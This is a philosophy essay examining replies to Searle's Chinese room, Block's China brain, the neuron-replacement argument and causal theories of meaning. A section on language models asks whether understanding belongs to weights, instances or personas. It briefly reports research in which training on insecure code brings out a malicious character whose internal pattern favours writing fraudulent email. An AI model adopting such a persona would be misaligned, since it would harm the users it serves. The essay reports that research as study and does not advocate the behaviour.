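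Searle is right about what he needs to show, and his ignorance of Chinese is more than an intuition, since anyone could test it by asking him in English what the story was about. But to refute strong AI he needs a case in which nothing understands, and questioning the operator tests only his own understanding. When people suggested in 1980 that the man and his bits of paper might understand Chinese together, Searle wrote that he was embarrassed even to answer because the idea seemed so implausible. Block's criticism is fair here, since implausibility is a poor guide to what a large and unfamiliar system can do. But Searle had already replied that he could memorize the whole rule book and still not understand Chinese, an answer that relies less on how strange the idea sounds.

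## Whether the whole system can understand when its operator does not

Searle offered the memorised rule book as an answer to what he calls the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room doesn't understand the story, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. The system also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and files of Chinese symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processor. Margaret Boden similarly thinks that people understand English but their brains don't, so we shouldn't expect to find understanding in whatever does the brain's job.

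Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, thinks that a critic can reject Searle's argument without claiming that the room understands anything. Searle infers that the system can't understand because the man inside it can't. This form of argument is invalid, since a company may sell pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a similar example, in which a company has taxable assets that its clerk lacks, because the law creates companies so that they can own things on people's behalf and does nothing comparable for rooms. That is true, but to show that the form is invalid, Copeland only needs an argument of the same form with a true premise and a false conclusion.

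### Searle outdoors

Searle answers by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorizes the rules and files and does all the work in his head, so he can even work outdoors. When someone hands him a question in Chinese about the burnt hamburger, he writes a correct answer, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

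At one number a second, without sleep, the man would need almost 13,000 years to memorise the 405 billion parameters of a modern program, LLaMa-3.1-405B. Damper thinks that nobody can know what it would be like to be someone who had done this. But Searle needs only the claim that somebody could follow rules for shapes without learning what the shapes stand for, and it is hard to see how the man would learn this from a longer list of rules. Damper also recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood them better as he used them. But a schoolchild has a teacher and knows that the problems are about numbers, while the man doesn't even know that he is answering questions.

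Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, with little contact between them. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and that somebody is asking about a restaurant, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

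This describes the Chinese subsystem from the man's point of view. He is the one who knows which squiggle comes next. If there is a second subsystem with its own knowledge, it may know about hamburgers and nothing about squiggles, just as a woman reading Chinese knows about hamburgers but not which of her neurons will fire next. Searle adds that the Chinese subsystem is merely part of the English one, because the man follows rules written in English. But his English plays the same role here as the circuits that carry out instructions in an electronic computer.

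Searle's better complaint is that the systems reply assumes what it ought to prove. The only reason he finds for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the program gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding. Copeland agrees with him on this. But a critic who only wants to resist Searle's argument doesn't have to believe in the subsystem and can instead ask how Searle knows it doesn't exist.

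### Whether part of him could understand

To rule out that the subsystem understands, Searle needs the premise that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle, and Searle never defends it.

Copeland argues that part of a person can do something the person can't. He imagines AI researchers who kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, leaving his other abilities intact. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with what was and what will be the case. The man can't make sense of the formulas he sees on a screen, yet a part of him is proving them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland made the same point in 2002 with the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch it, but most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve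 a tensor equation.

Searle could say that the kidnapped man can now prove the theorems because a part of him can. But if Searle dismisses the man's sincere denial that he can prove them, he must also dismiss the memoriser's denial that he understands Chinese.

Searle could also answer both examples by saying that the cricketer's brain solves no equations, just as a nail calculates nothing, and that the cortex proves theorems only for the researchers who read the screen. The examples would then show that part of a person can produce results the person can't, but not that the part can understand something the person doesn't.

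Copeland's liver variation is harder to answer. The researchers get the man's liver to emulate a brain, with its own inputs and outputs. Searle would object that emulating a brain isn't enough for understanding, so suppose they instead filled the liver with living nerve tissue that had all the causal powers of a Chinese woman's brain. On Searle's own account, that tissue would understand Chinese, while the man around it would not. Searle can't reply that only whole people understand, because Copeland quotes him as finding nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. He could deny that the tissue is part of the man, but he would then have to explain why a program running in the man's head is part of him in the sense Searle's argument requires.

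The principle therefore does not always hold, even on Searle's assumptions. He could still be right that the memorised program understands nothing, but he would need a different argument for it.

### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle also thinks that the systems reply leads to absurd results. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then his stomach understands something, because under some description it processes information and runs any number of programs. The same goes for his heart and liver. Searle doesn't accept that the Chinese system differs from the stomach by taking in information rather than food, because he finds no information in either the Chinese symbols or the food. The programmers find information in the symbols because they interpret them, and they could interpret the food in the same way.

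Searle also dismisses McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He argues that a science of the mind is supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if everything counts as having a mind.

A functionalist can answer that a particular kind of causal organisation, not just any program, produces an understanding of Chinese. A stomach may run a simple program for releasing acid when food arrives, but would fail Chalmers's test for the Chinese program, because it has no parts that affect one another as that program's variables do.

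This deals with the stomach example, but the functionalist still has to say which organisations count and why. In the comments on a 2022 post on his blog, the philosopher Alexander Pruss raises a difficulty about consciousness that also affects understanding. If not every process that could count as a computation really is one, we need a rule for telling which are, and all we know about the rule is that our own brains satisfy it. We couldn't tell whether aliens or a particular kind of chip satisfied it.

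Pruss considers adding a requirement that a system performs a computation only if a programmer or evolution gave it that function. A stomach would then never run a program for Chinese, since its function is to digest food. He thinks this solution has a major drawback, because whether something is conscious now would depend partly on what a programmer had intended or what had happened millions of years ago. Such dependence on the past is strange for pain, but less strange for knowing what a word means, since words have their meanings partly because of how people used them in the past.

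### A mind that is neither the man nor the machine

Some critics think "the system understands" states the objection poorly. In 1980 Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the virtual mind reply and compares such minds to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and the console is neither of them.

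The philosopher David Cole developed this reply by asking what the conversation in the room would be like. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants. A program that could pass a demanding Turing test would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle's own height, breakfast, memories and opinions would have no effect on the replies, and his only trait that would matter is his industriousness.

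Cole then imagines that the program also answers questions in Korean. Suppose the Chinese answers describe a mathematics teacher in Chengdu who can't stand fish and knows no Korean, while the Korean answers describe a retired fisherman who eats fish every day and knows no Chinese. A single mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so Cole concludes that if there are minds here, there are two. Neither is the operator, who knows neither language. They can't both be the whole system either, because there is only one system.

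An actor can play two characters who don't speak each other's language without having two minds, but her lines make sense because she understands both parts. The operator understands nothing that would explain the teacher's answers or the fisherman's.

Cole's case shows how many minds there would be if there were any, but not whether there are any. Someone could build two of Block's look-up machines into one cabinet, with Aunt Bertha's conversations on one list and a Korean uncle's on the other. The machines would have different memories and opinions, but neither would have a mind. Cole's main conclusion allows for this, since he claims only that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than the operator.

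Pruss used to find the Chinese room argument extremely convincing. He now thinks it raises no problem beyond one that computers already raise. If computers can understand things, one computer could run two processes that understand different things and share almost nothing. We could call this one person with two centres of understanding, or two persons. If it is one person, the number of persons depends on the number of pieces of hardware, and it isn't clear how many pieces there are if somebody glues two processors together. If it is two, persons are running programs, so they stop existing whenever the programs pause. Pruss thinks we would then have to say that people stop existing when they sleep deeply enough.

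One of Pruss's readers used the Chinese room to argue against the inner mind. If that mind understands Chinese because it runs a program, the reader argued, we can replace it with a second clerk who runs the same program and understands nothing. If somebody then posits another mind inside the second clerk, we can replace that one too, and so on forever, which is the homunculus regress again. Pruss answers that the clerk, not the inner mind, runs the program. The mind consists of the program running, so a second clerk could not take its place.

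Damper reports that the psychologist Stevan Harnad considers the outdoor version of the argument decisive and the idea of a second mind inside Searle "ad hoc". The charge is partly fair, since critics usually mention the second mind only after Searle has memorised the room's rules, and they have no separate evidence for it. But strong AI implied all along that the right program would produce understanding wherever it ran, including in a man's head. Harnad also says that such speculations show only that the Chinese room argument is not a proof. Damper suspects that the people Harnad criticises would gladly agree.

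The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects that carrying out the steps would have to produce a disembodied understanding that never touches the consciousness of the person doing them. He finds this especially implausible if the room is the size of India and Indians do the processing. But in so large a crowd each person would do a tiny fraction of the work, and there is no obvious reason why any resulting understanding should reach anyone's consciousness. The objection is stronger against the man who has memorised everything, because all the work then goes on in his mind. Even there, Penrose relies on how implausible the second mind seems, as Searle did with the man and his bits of paper.

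### The argument its defenders still need

Searle needs a case in which the right program runs and nothing understands. The systems reply and the virtual mind reply show that he hasn't established one, but they don't show that anything running the right program does understand. Copeland rejects Searle's argument but thinks Schank's program understood nothing. Maudlin, who rejects computational theories of consciousness, still says that Searle has done nothing to rule out two separate minds in one place.

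To show that the room understands Chinese, a defender needs an argument that doesn't depend on the operator. Good answers aren't enough, because Block's machine gives them too. She would have to say what internal organisation is sufficient for grasping reasons and show that the program has it. She would also have to explain how anything in the room could be about hamburgers when no one inside has a use for the word. She might argue that a Chinese woman's brain understands because of how its neurons affect one another, and that the room has the same organisation. Searle would agree that the woman's brain understands but deny that its organisation is the reason, so the defender would also have to show that it is.

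### Which part of a language model would understand

A chatbot has no operator to question, but it still isn't obvious what would be doing the understanding. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to virtual entities, each belonging to a particular conversation. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which people can attribute from behaviour without deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare his answer with several others in *Where is the Mind?*.

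| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The design and its parameters, also called weights | It doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones |
| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation may use many machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A company may switch models halfway through |
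| Thread | The series of virtual instances that continue one conversation | The later model may have none of the earlier one's internal states |
| Persona | A stable character that the model adopts | The character may change or disappear during a conversation |

Hardware is a poor candidate for what does the understanding, for the same reason that Cole's operator was. A server in New York may produce one part of a reply and a server in Texas the next, while each also works on other people's conversations. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a virtual instance to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real even though no single machine contains it. The comparison answers anyone who thinks only solid objects exist. But the cart holds a book only because the shop and its customers treat certain records that way, and Searle would say that the chatbot's words likewise have meaning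 only because people treat them as meaningful.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread because of what happens when a company switches models during a conversation. A language model stores numbers for each token it processes and uses them to produce later tokens. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before writing the first word, Claude had formed an internal representation of "rabbit", and its line ended with that word. If another model had taken over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it couldn't have used Claude's stored numbers. It would have had to process the text from the start and form its own plan, and it might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would have contained two successive minds, if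 it contained any.

If the conversation moves to another server with the same model, that server can rebuild almost exactly the same numbers from the text, as if everyone in the hall went home and a second crowd with identical cards repeated the work so far. Beckmann and Butlin allow that this might be one interrupted instance or a series of instances.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts from one token to the next in a way that would amount to a single mind. He thinks little connects the steps except the transcript and the unchanged weights, so the character in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers also connect the steps. When Llama 3 70B produces its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The quantity alone proves little, since a weather simulation also passes millions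 of numbers from each step to the next. The plan to end on "rabbit" is better evidence, because it is a specific state that forms early and guides what the model writes afterwards.

Personas are the closest thing in a language model to Cole's two speakers. Companies train their chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant, but the same weights can also produce a malicious character. In some experiments, training a model on insecure computer code was enough to bring that character out. Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model acted as the assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but it was strong for the fraudulent email when the model acted as the malicious character. So the preference seems to belong to the character rather than to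 the weights, which both characters share. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that the mind is a persona, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which a model adopts it.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that searching for the interlocutor's physical location is a dead end, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He is right that choosing a candidate doesn't show that it understands, but the choice affects what counts as evidence. Suppose a chatbot tells one person that a failed harvest will raise the price of rice and tells another that it will lower it. If the model is what understands, it has contradicted itself about something very simple. If each conversation has its own virtual instance, one instance has made a mistake, and the other may understand the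 price of rice perfectly well.

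## People or chips in place of neurons

A visitor searching the hall for what understands Chinese would see only people passing slips. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz described a similar visit in his *Monadology* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until someone could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, and so not to a machine.

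But a visitor to the nine adders wouldn't see any addition either, unless she followed the slips from one person to the next. Thinking might also be invisible to anyone who looks at the parts one at a time. As the encyclopedia points out, a visitor walking through an enlarged brain would see little more than cells squirting chemicals at one another. Leibniz could accept that, since he didn't think that matter perceives. Searle and most of his critics believe that brains think, so they can't use the mill against machines without also using it against brains. Leibniz was still right that we can't yet explain a thought from its parts, as we can explain a sum from what the nine people do.

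### A robot with a crowd in its head

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) replaces Leibniz's moving parts with people. Block was attacking functionalism, and he began with a simple version that identifies each mental state with a state in a machine table. The table gives the machine's output and next state for every combination of current state and input. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. Four people could run it, each handling one entry in the table, with a card on the wall showing the current state.

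| Person | State on the card | Coin | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | Nickel | Gives nothing and changes the card to S2 |
| 2 | S1 | Dime | Gives a Coke |
| 3 | S2 | Nickel | Gives a Coke and changes the card to S1 |
| 4 | S2 | Dime | Gives a Coke and a nickel, and changes the card to S1 |

The machine is in S2 when somebody has already paid five cents. No functionalist thinks that the machine wants the other five cents, but the simple theory explains human desires in the same way, with a much larger table.

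Block then imagines a robot that looks like you but has a head full of little men. Nerves from its sense organs switch on lights in the head, and buttons there control its muscles. One man's only task is to wait until a card shows G and light 17 goes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. Together the men follow a table that describes you, so the robot behaves as you would.

To make this more realistic, Block replaces the little men with the billion inhabitants of China. For one hour, the government, which has come to believe in functionalism, gives everyone a two-way radio linked to other citizens and the robot's body. Satellites display the current state where the whole country can see it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lawrence Davis had described something similar at MIT in 1974. In his version, people in offices connected by telephone lines do the work of the brain's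 pain system. If functionalism is true, their work is enough to put the robot in real pain.

Philosophers often retell Block's story with each citizen in place of a neuron. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* does this and admits that China has too few people for the job and that they would get bored and careless. In Block's own text, each citizen looks after one entry of the table, which makes the task much harder. A 30-bit memory can be in more than a billion states, and every state needs at least one entry, so Block's China couldn't run a machine with even that much memory. Sixty people in the hall could store the same 30 bits.

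Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that the Churchlands made a related objection. They calculated that an adequate table for a mind would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> little men, a crowd so large that we can't judge it by our intuitions about a billion. The figure is so large because each man has only one line of the table. But a memory of about 100 million bits has that many states, and 200 million people could hold it in pairs like Ann and Beth, each pair storing one bit. Many more people would have to work out what comes next, but we could still imagine the crowd.

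### From headaches to understanding

Block was mainly concerned with conscious experience. He doubted that there is anything it is like to be the robot, and therefore that it could have a headache. He also questioned whether it has any mental states at all, but his case against its understanding anything is much weaker than his case against its having headaches.

It seems possible that two people function in exactly the same way even though tomatoes look to one the way grass looks to the other. Block found it hard to imagine anything comparable for beliefs. If one person thinks rice is poisonous and wheat is safe, and another thinks the reverse, sooner or later they will eat different things. He describes an exception in a footnote. A man in a remote Arctic village doesn't know that he has lenses in his eyes that swap red and green, and he also confuses the words "red" and "green". The two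 effects cancel out, so he calls a green patch "green" like everyone else, but he believes it is red. Block thought this problem presumably affects only beliefs about qualities like colour.

He even gave a reason to credit some crowds with memories and beliefs. Suppose psychologists discover that remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like record of it. If one of the little men stores such a record, and the others use it as the parts of a human mind would, any psychological theory true of us is also true of the crowd. It is hard to see what better reason we could have for saying that the crowd remembers. But this applies only if the crowd processes information as we do. The original robot follows a table that reproduces your behaviour, and it may do so in a way that is nothing like human psychology.

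Block also argued that the robot winces because somebody designed it to imitate us, so we don't have to suppose that it is in pain. This argument works less well for understanding. If a designer wants a crowd to answer any sum as the classmate with the counters would, she has to give it a method, because no list of answers would be long enough. The crowd then has a method even though she designed it to imitate him.

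### Minds made of minds

Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, had tried to exclude such crowds. In 1967 he stipulated that nothing can feel pain if it is made of parts that each have the kind of organisation that feeling pain requires. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single sufferer.

Block could find no satisfactory version of this rule. Denying minds only to things made entirely of parts with minds would not rule out his robot, whose mechanical body has no mind of its own, while denying them to anything with even one such part would rule out pregnant women. The most promising version rules out a thing only if a part with a mind plays a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

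To refute this version, Block imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are smaller than electrons. They build ships the size of our elementary particles and fly them in patterns that imitate oxygen, carbon and other elements. You settle there without knowing this, breathe the air and grow food, and after a few years your body consists mainly of these ships. Your synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another, work just as before. Block thinks you would be no less able to think or feel pain, although your body now depends on the pilots' minds.

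The example is far-fetched, but it is a good answer to Putnam. His rule also has the odd consequence that if four transistors replaced each person, the hall would go through the same steps but would no longer be excluded from having a mind.

Block explained the difference by how the minds of the parts contribute to the whole. The pilots change only the physics underlying your neurons, whereas the robot full of little men has no neurons and may not share your psychology. He also considered a robot in which a billion little men each imitate one neuron, but he thought our intuitions about that case were unclear.

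### Water pipes and a gym

Some critics of the Chinese room proposed a case like this with a computer in place of the men. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese woman's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. The critics asked whether we could deny that the machine understands the story without also denying that she does. Searle called this the brain simulator reply. He thought it odd coming from believers in strong AI, because they had claimed that we can learn how the mind works without knowing how the brain works.

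In Searle's answer, the man in the room operates a system of water pipes with a connection for every synapse in the woman's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up which taps to turn, and after all the right "firings" an answer comes out. Searle says the man doesn't understand Chinese and neither do the pipes. If someone suggests that they understand it together, Searle replies that the man could do all the firings in his imagination instead. Searle concludes that the simulation copies the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

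The pipes are less convincing than the original room. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that Searle no longer relies only on the man's ignorance, because the man now just helps move the water. Searle also relies on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, which is similar to Leibniz's feeling about the mill.

Searle admitted that he would believe a robot with a simulated brain had a mind if it behaved just like a human being and he knew nothing else about it. If he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour, he would no longer have a reason to believe this. But a complete account of a woman's neurons would also explain what she says, and nobody would conclude from it that she had never understood language.

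In 1990 Searle extended his argument to artificial neural networks, which the Churchlands considered more promising than programs like Schank's. He imagined a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. They could produce correct answers in Chinese without knowing any Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what a Chinese word means. The Churchlands answered that no neuron understands English either, although the whole brain does.

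Searle accepts that a big enough gym might have mental features that the men lack, but he denies that computation could be the reason, because one man can compute step by step whatever the gym computes in parallel. His answer therefore depends on the original Chinese room, and the man's failure to understand Chinese there doesn't show that nothing understands it. The comparison between the man and the gym is even weaker if he gets the same answers by some method other than calculating each unit of the network in turn.

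### Neurons that doubt the brain

In 1984 David Cole imagined the reverse of the gym case, in which each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of receiving chemicals, firing, and releasing chemicals to its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports his view that these neurons would find it implausible that together they understood English, since none of them does. They would be wrong, because Cole understands English. Even if the neurons all thought in Chinese, he would still know no Chinese.

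Cole's story assumes that his brain gives him understanding. Searle accepts this, but a story that starts from that assumption can't show that a gym understands. It does show that the people in the gym are poor judges of whether it does. They know their own jobs very well, but so do the neurons in Cole's story, and the neurons can't tell from this that he understands.

### One neuron at a time

Another argument starts with someone who certainly understands and changes her brain a little at a time. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, sketched it in his 1980 response to Searle. Suppose surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with chips that give the same output for every input. Pylyshyn thought Searle's view implied that you would probably keep talking as you do now "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

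Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, worked through the operation in detail. He was writing about consciousness, but the steps are the same for a woman who understands Chinese:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip. It detects the electrical and chemical signals that arrive, calculates what the neuron would have done, and sends out the right signals. The neurons around it receive what they would have received anyway, so they behave as before.
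2. Surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now communicate digitally, without chemicals.
3. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. The chips still connect to her eyes, ears and muscles.

At every stage her muscles receive the same signals they would have received without the operation. She reads the same newspapers, gives the same explanation of why a failed harvest raises the price of rice, and insists that she understands it. Her insistence is weak evidence, because the chips would produce it whether or not she understood.

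Even if replacing one neuron never destroys understanding, replacing all of them might, just as a heap of sand can survive the loss of any one grain but not the loss of every grain. Chalmers asks how the loss of understanding would happen. If the final system lacks something that the original person had, it must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually.

If the woman's understanding of Chinese disappeared suddenly as chips replaced her neurons, then replacing a single neuron out of about 100 billion removed it. Surgeons could turn her understanding on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip, while she talked without a pause. Chalmers points out that no fundamental law we know of has jumps like this. Surgeons could also repeat the experiment inside the critical neuron, until replacing just a few molecules removed her understanding.

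For the gradual case, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway through the operation. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but perhaps he sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He is conscious and rational, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers admits that this may not be contradictory, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone could be so out of touch with his own experience.

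A gradual loss of understanding is even harder to describe. Searle understood German less well than French, but someone with a weaker grasp of a language normally misses things. The half-replaced woman misses nothing she would have noticed before. She can explain her answers and apply them to new cases, and her internal states still depend on one another in the same way. Accounts that explain understanding by abilities or models imply that she has lost no understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness can say that both fade together, but then has to accept that people like Joe could exist.

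### Three outcomes of the operation

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle described three possible outcomes of a similar operation, one of which is that the patient's mind continues as before. He can accept this, since he allows that silicon might have the causal powers of a brain. But if any device that sends the right signals would preserve the mind, a person could serve as one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a patient called Otto has artificial neurons that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. When a light goes on, Searle works some valves and switches according to a program, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals. If chips would preserve Otto's understanding but Searle's switches would not, some difference between them must matter to understanding, even though the other neurons in Otto's head would receive the same signals from either.

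Another possibility is that the mind fades while the behaviour stays the same. Searle imagines a patient who is going blind as the chips go in. When doctors hold up a red object, he wants to shout that he can't see, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. This doesn't fit the operation, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without it, and the chips do what the missing ones did. It isn't clear what in the patient's head could produce the new thought that he is going blind. Searle would do better to say that the patient's experience fades without his noticing, but then the patient, like Joe, would be wrong about his own experience.

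In the remaining outcome, the mind is unharmed but the patient can't move or speak, and the doctors think he is dead. This could happen if the chips were faulty, but not in the operation that Pylyshyn and Chalmers describe, because there the muscles receive the same signals as before.

Searle could hold that some devices preserve the mind and that others let it fade unnoticed. To be persuasive, he would have to say which causal powers the mind-preserving devices have, and he doesn't know. The replacement argument is therefore a stronger objection to his view than the systems reply, but it doesn't refute him, because unnoticed fading is strange but not impossible.

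The argument also depends on whether anything except a neuron can do a neuron's job. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that let only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials have the organisation that consciousness requires. Even if chips or people can do the job, the woman has a body and has spent years buying and cooking rice, while a hall built from scratch receives only strings of 0s and 1s and has no such body or experience. So someone can accept that the woman still understands after the operation but deny that the hall does.

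### Whether a neuron is like a transistor

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical description of neurons that made them look much like logic gates. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once, unless an inhibitory input is also active. With two excitatory inputs, it works as an OR gate if one active input is enough and as an AND gate if it needs both, so a few people with NAND cards could replace it.

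Real neurons can do more than McCulloch–Pitts neurons. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported recordings from human brain tissue removed during surgery. Some dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, responded strongly when an input was just large enough to trigger them and more weakly when it was larger. In the researchers' model, a dendrite like this could detect when exactly one of two inputs was active. No single McCulloch–Pitts neuron can do that, and in the hall it takes persons 1 to 4 working together.

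In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers of simple units. A much shallower network was enough when they removed the neuron model's NMDA receptors, which respond to a chemical signal only if the voltage is also right.

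The number of layers needed partly depends on what each unit can do. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same model neuron using an artificial neuron with slowly fading memories of earlier inputs. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the deep network had needed millions. If each of 100 billion neurons needed 10,000 operations every millisecond, one second of brain activity would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Eight billion people each doing one operation a minute would need about 240 years, compared with 87 days on Sejnowski's estimate.

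A neuron is a poor match for a transistor, but this mostly changes the number of homunculi. A chip can run an eight-layer network just as it can run a single gate, and a neuron that takes thousands of people to imitate still can't read Chinese. But the surgeons' replacements would have to do more than copy firing. They would also have to strengthen and weaken their connections as neurons do. Beniaguev's networks imitate a neuron whose connections never change, so a woman with them in her head would have trouble learning new words. Chalmers allows for additions of this kind, and says that if glia turn out to matter, the surgeons should replace them as well.

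The argument would be seriously weakened if neurons affected one another in ways that no program could approximate closely enough. The studies by Beniaguev's and Spieler's groups can't rule this out, because the neuron they copied was already a computer program.

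## How a machine's symbols could be about anything

The woman with chips for neurons has eaten hamburgers, but Searle's locked room has had no contact with them. The Chinese word for hamburger, *hanbaobao*, only enters and leaves the room on paper, so it is not obvious that the word is about anything there.

To settle this, we would need to know what makes a state in a head or a machine about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have several theories, which disagree about whether *hanbaobao* is about hamburgers in three cases: the sealed room, a computer connected to a robot's camera and arms, and a language model that has learnt from text by people who had eaten hamburgers.

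### A camera for the room

According to the robot reply, the room fails to understand only because it is sealed off from the world. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or tasted one, or have heard people compare it with things we already knew. Supporters would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could learn words as a child does. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Fodor, Dennett, Boden and Harnad among those who have endorsed a version of the robot reply.

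Searle is right that the reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. But he also denies that the robot would understand anything, and to show this he imagines himself inside it. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands out move its legs, but he knows neither fact. If a hamburger is in front of the camera, he just has more shapes to match. He calls himself the robot's homunculus, though unlike the traditional one he doesn't know what is going on.

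In his 1980 response to Searle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, Fodor agreed that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had tested only one way of connecting symbols to the world, through a man sitting in the robot's head. Even if that connection is the wrong one, another might be right.

Fodor's logic is sound, but he admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones. It is hard to see why the man in Searle's example would be a wrong one, since he passes on exactly the symbols that a chip would. In 1991 Fodor proposed that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms of his argument, since it implies that a man who sets out to carry out a program's steps thereby fails to do so. Fodor's rule would also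 disqualify the hall and Turing's paper machine, and it is hard to find any reason for it except that it blocks Searle's example.

The robot reply is stronger when combined with the systems reply. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it may name an old friend, whereas Searle, asked the same thing in English over the telephone, would say he sees only the walls of his room. The question is then whether the robot's connections with the world give its symbols content, even though Searle doesn't understand them. The philosopher Tim Crane suggested instead that a man who had memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. He probably would, but he would be using his own eyes and everything he already knew about restaurants, so his success wouldn't tell us much about the program.

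### Causes

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anybody notices it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this idea in 1981. On his definition, a signal carries the information that there is a fire if the probability of a fire is 1 given the signal and lower without it. If one of the robot's states occurred only when a hamburger was in front of the camera, that state would carry information about hamburgers. Searle said that the information in such a machine is in the eyes of its programmers, but on Dretske's definition the state would carry information even if no programmer interpreted it.

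However, a signal of this kind can't be wrong in the way a thought can. Suppose a rubber hamburger in a shop window also sets off the robot's state. The probability of a real hamburger given that state is then less than 1, so the state carries only the information that there is a real hamburger or a rubber one. We want to say that the robot made a mistake, but the theory implies that it was right about something less specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor with the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head can cause a state, why does it mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"?

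Fodor's own solution is that rubber hamburgers set off the state only because real ones do. If real ones stopped setting it off, rubber ones would stop too, but engineers could stop the robot from responding to rubber ones without affecting its response to real ones. The state is therefore about real hamburgers, and the robot makes an error when a rubber one sets it off. This gives the right answer, but it isn't clear why one connection should depend on the other unless the state has the job of detecting real hamburgers, which is what we were trying to explain.

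Causal theories also raise a problem for brains. Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always lived in a vat, fed signals by a computer, couldn't wonder whether it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would have no connection with vats. Such a brain might have every chemical power that Searle requires. If Putnam is right, those powers are not enough for a word to be about a particular thing in the world.

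### Functions

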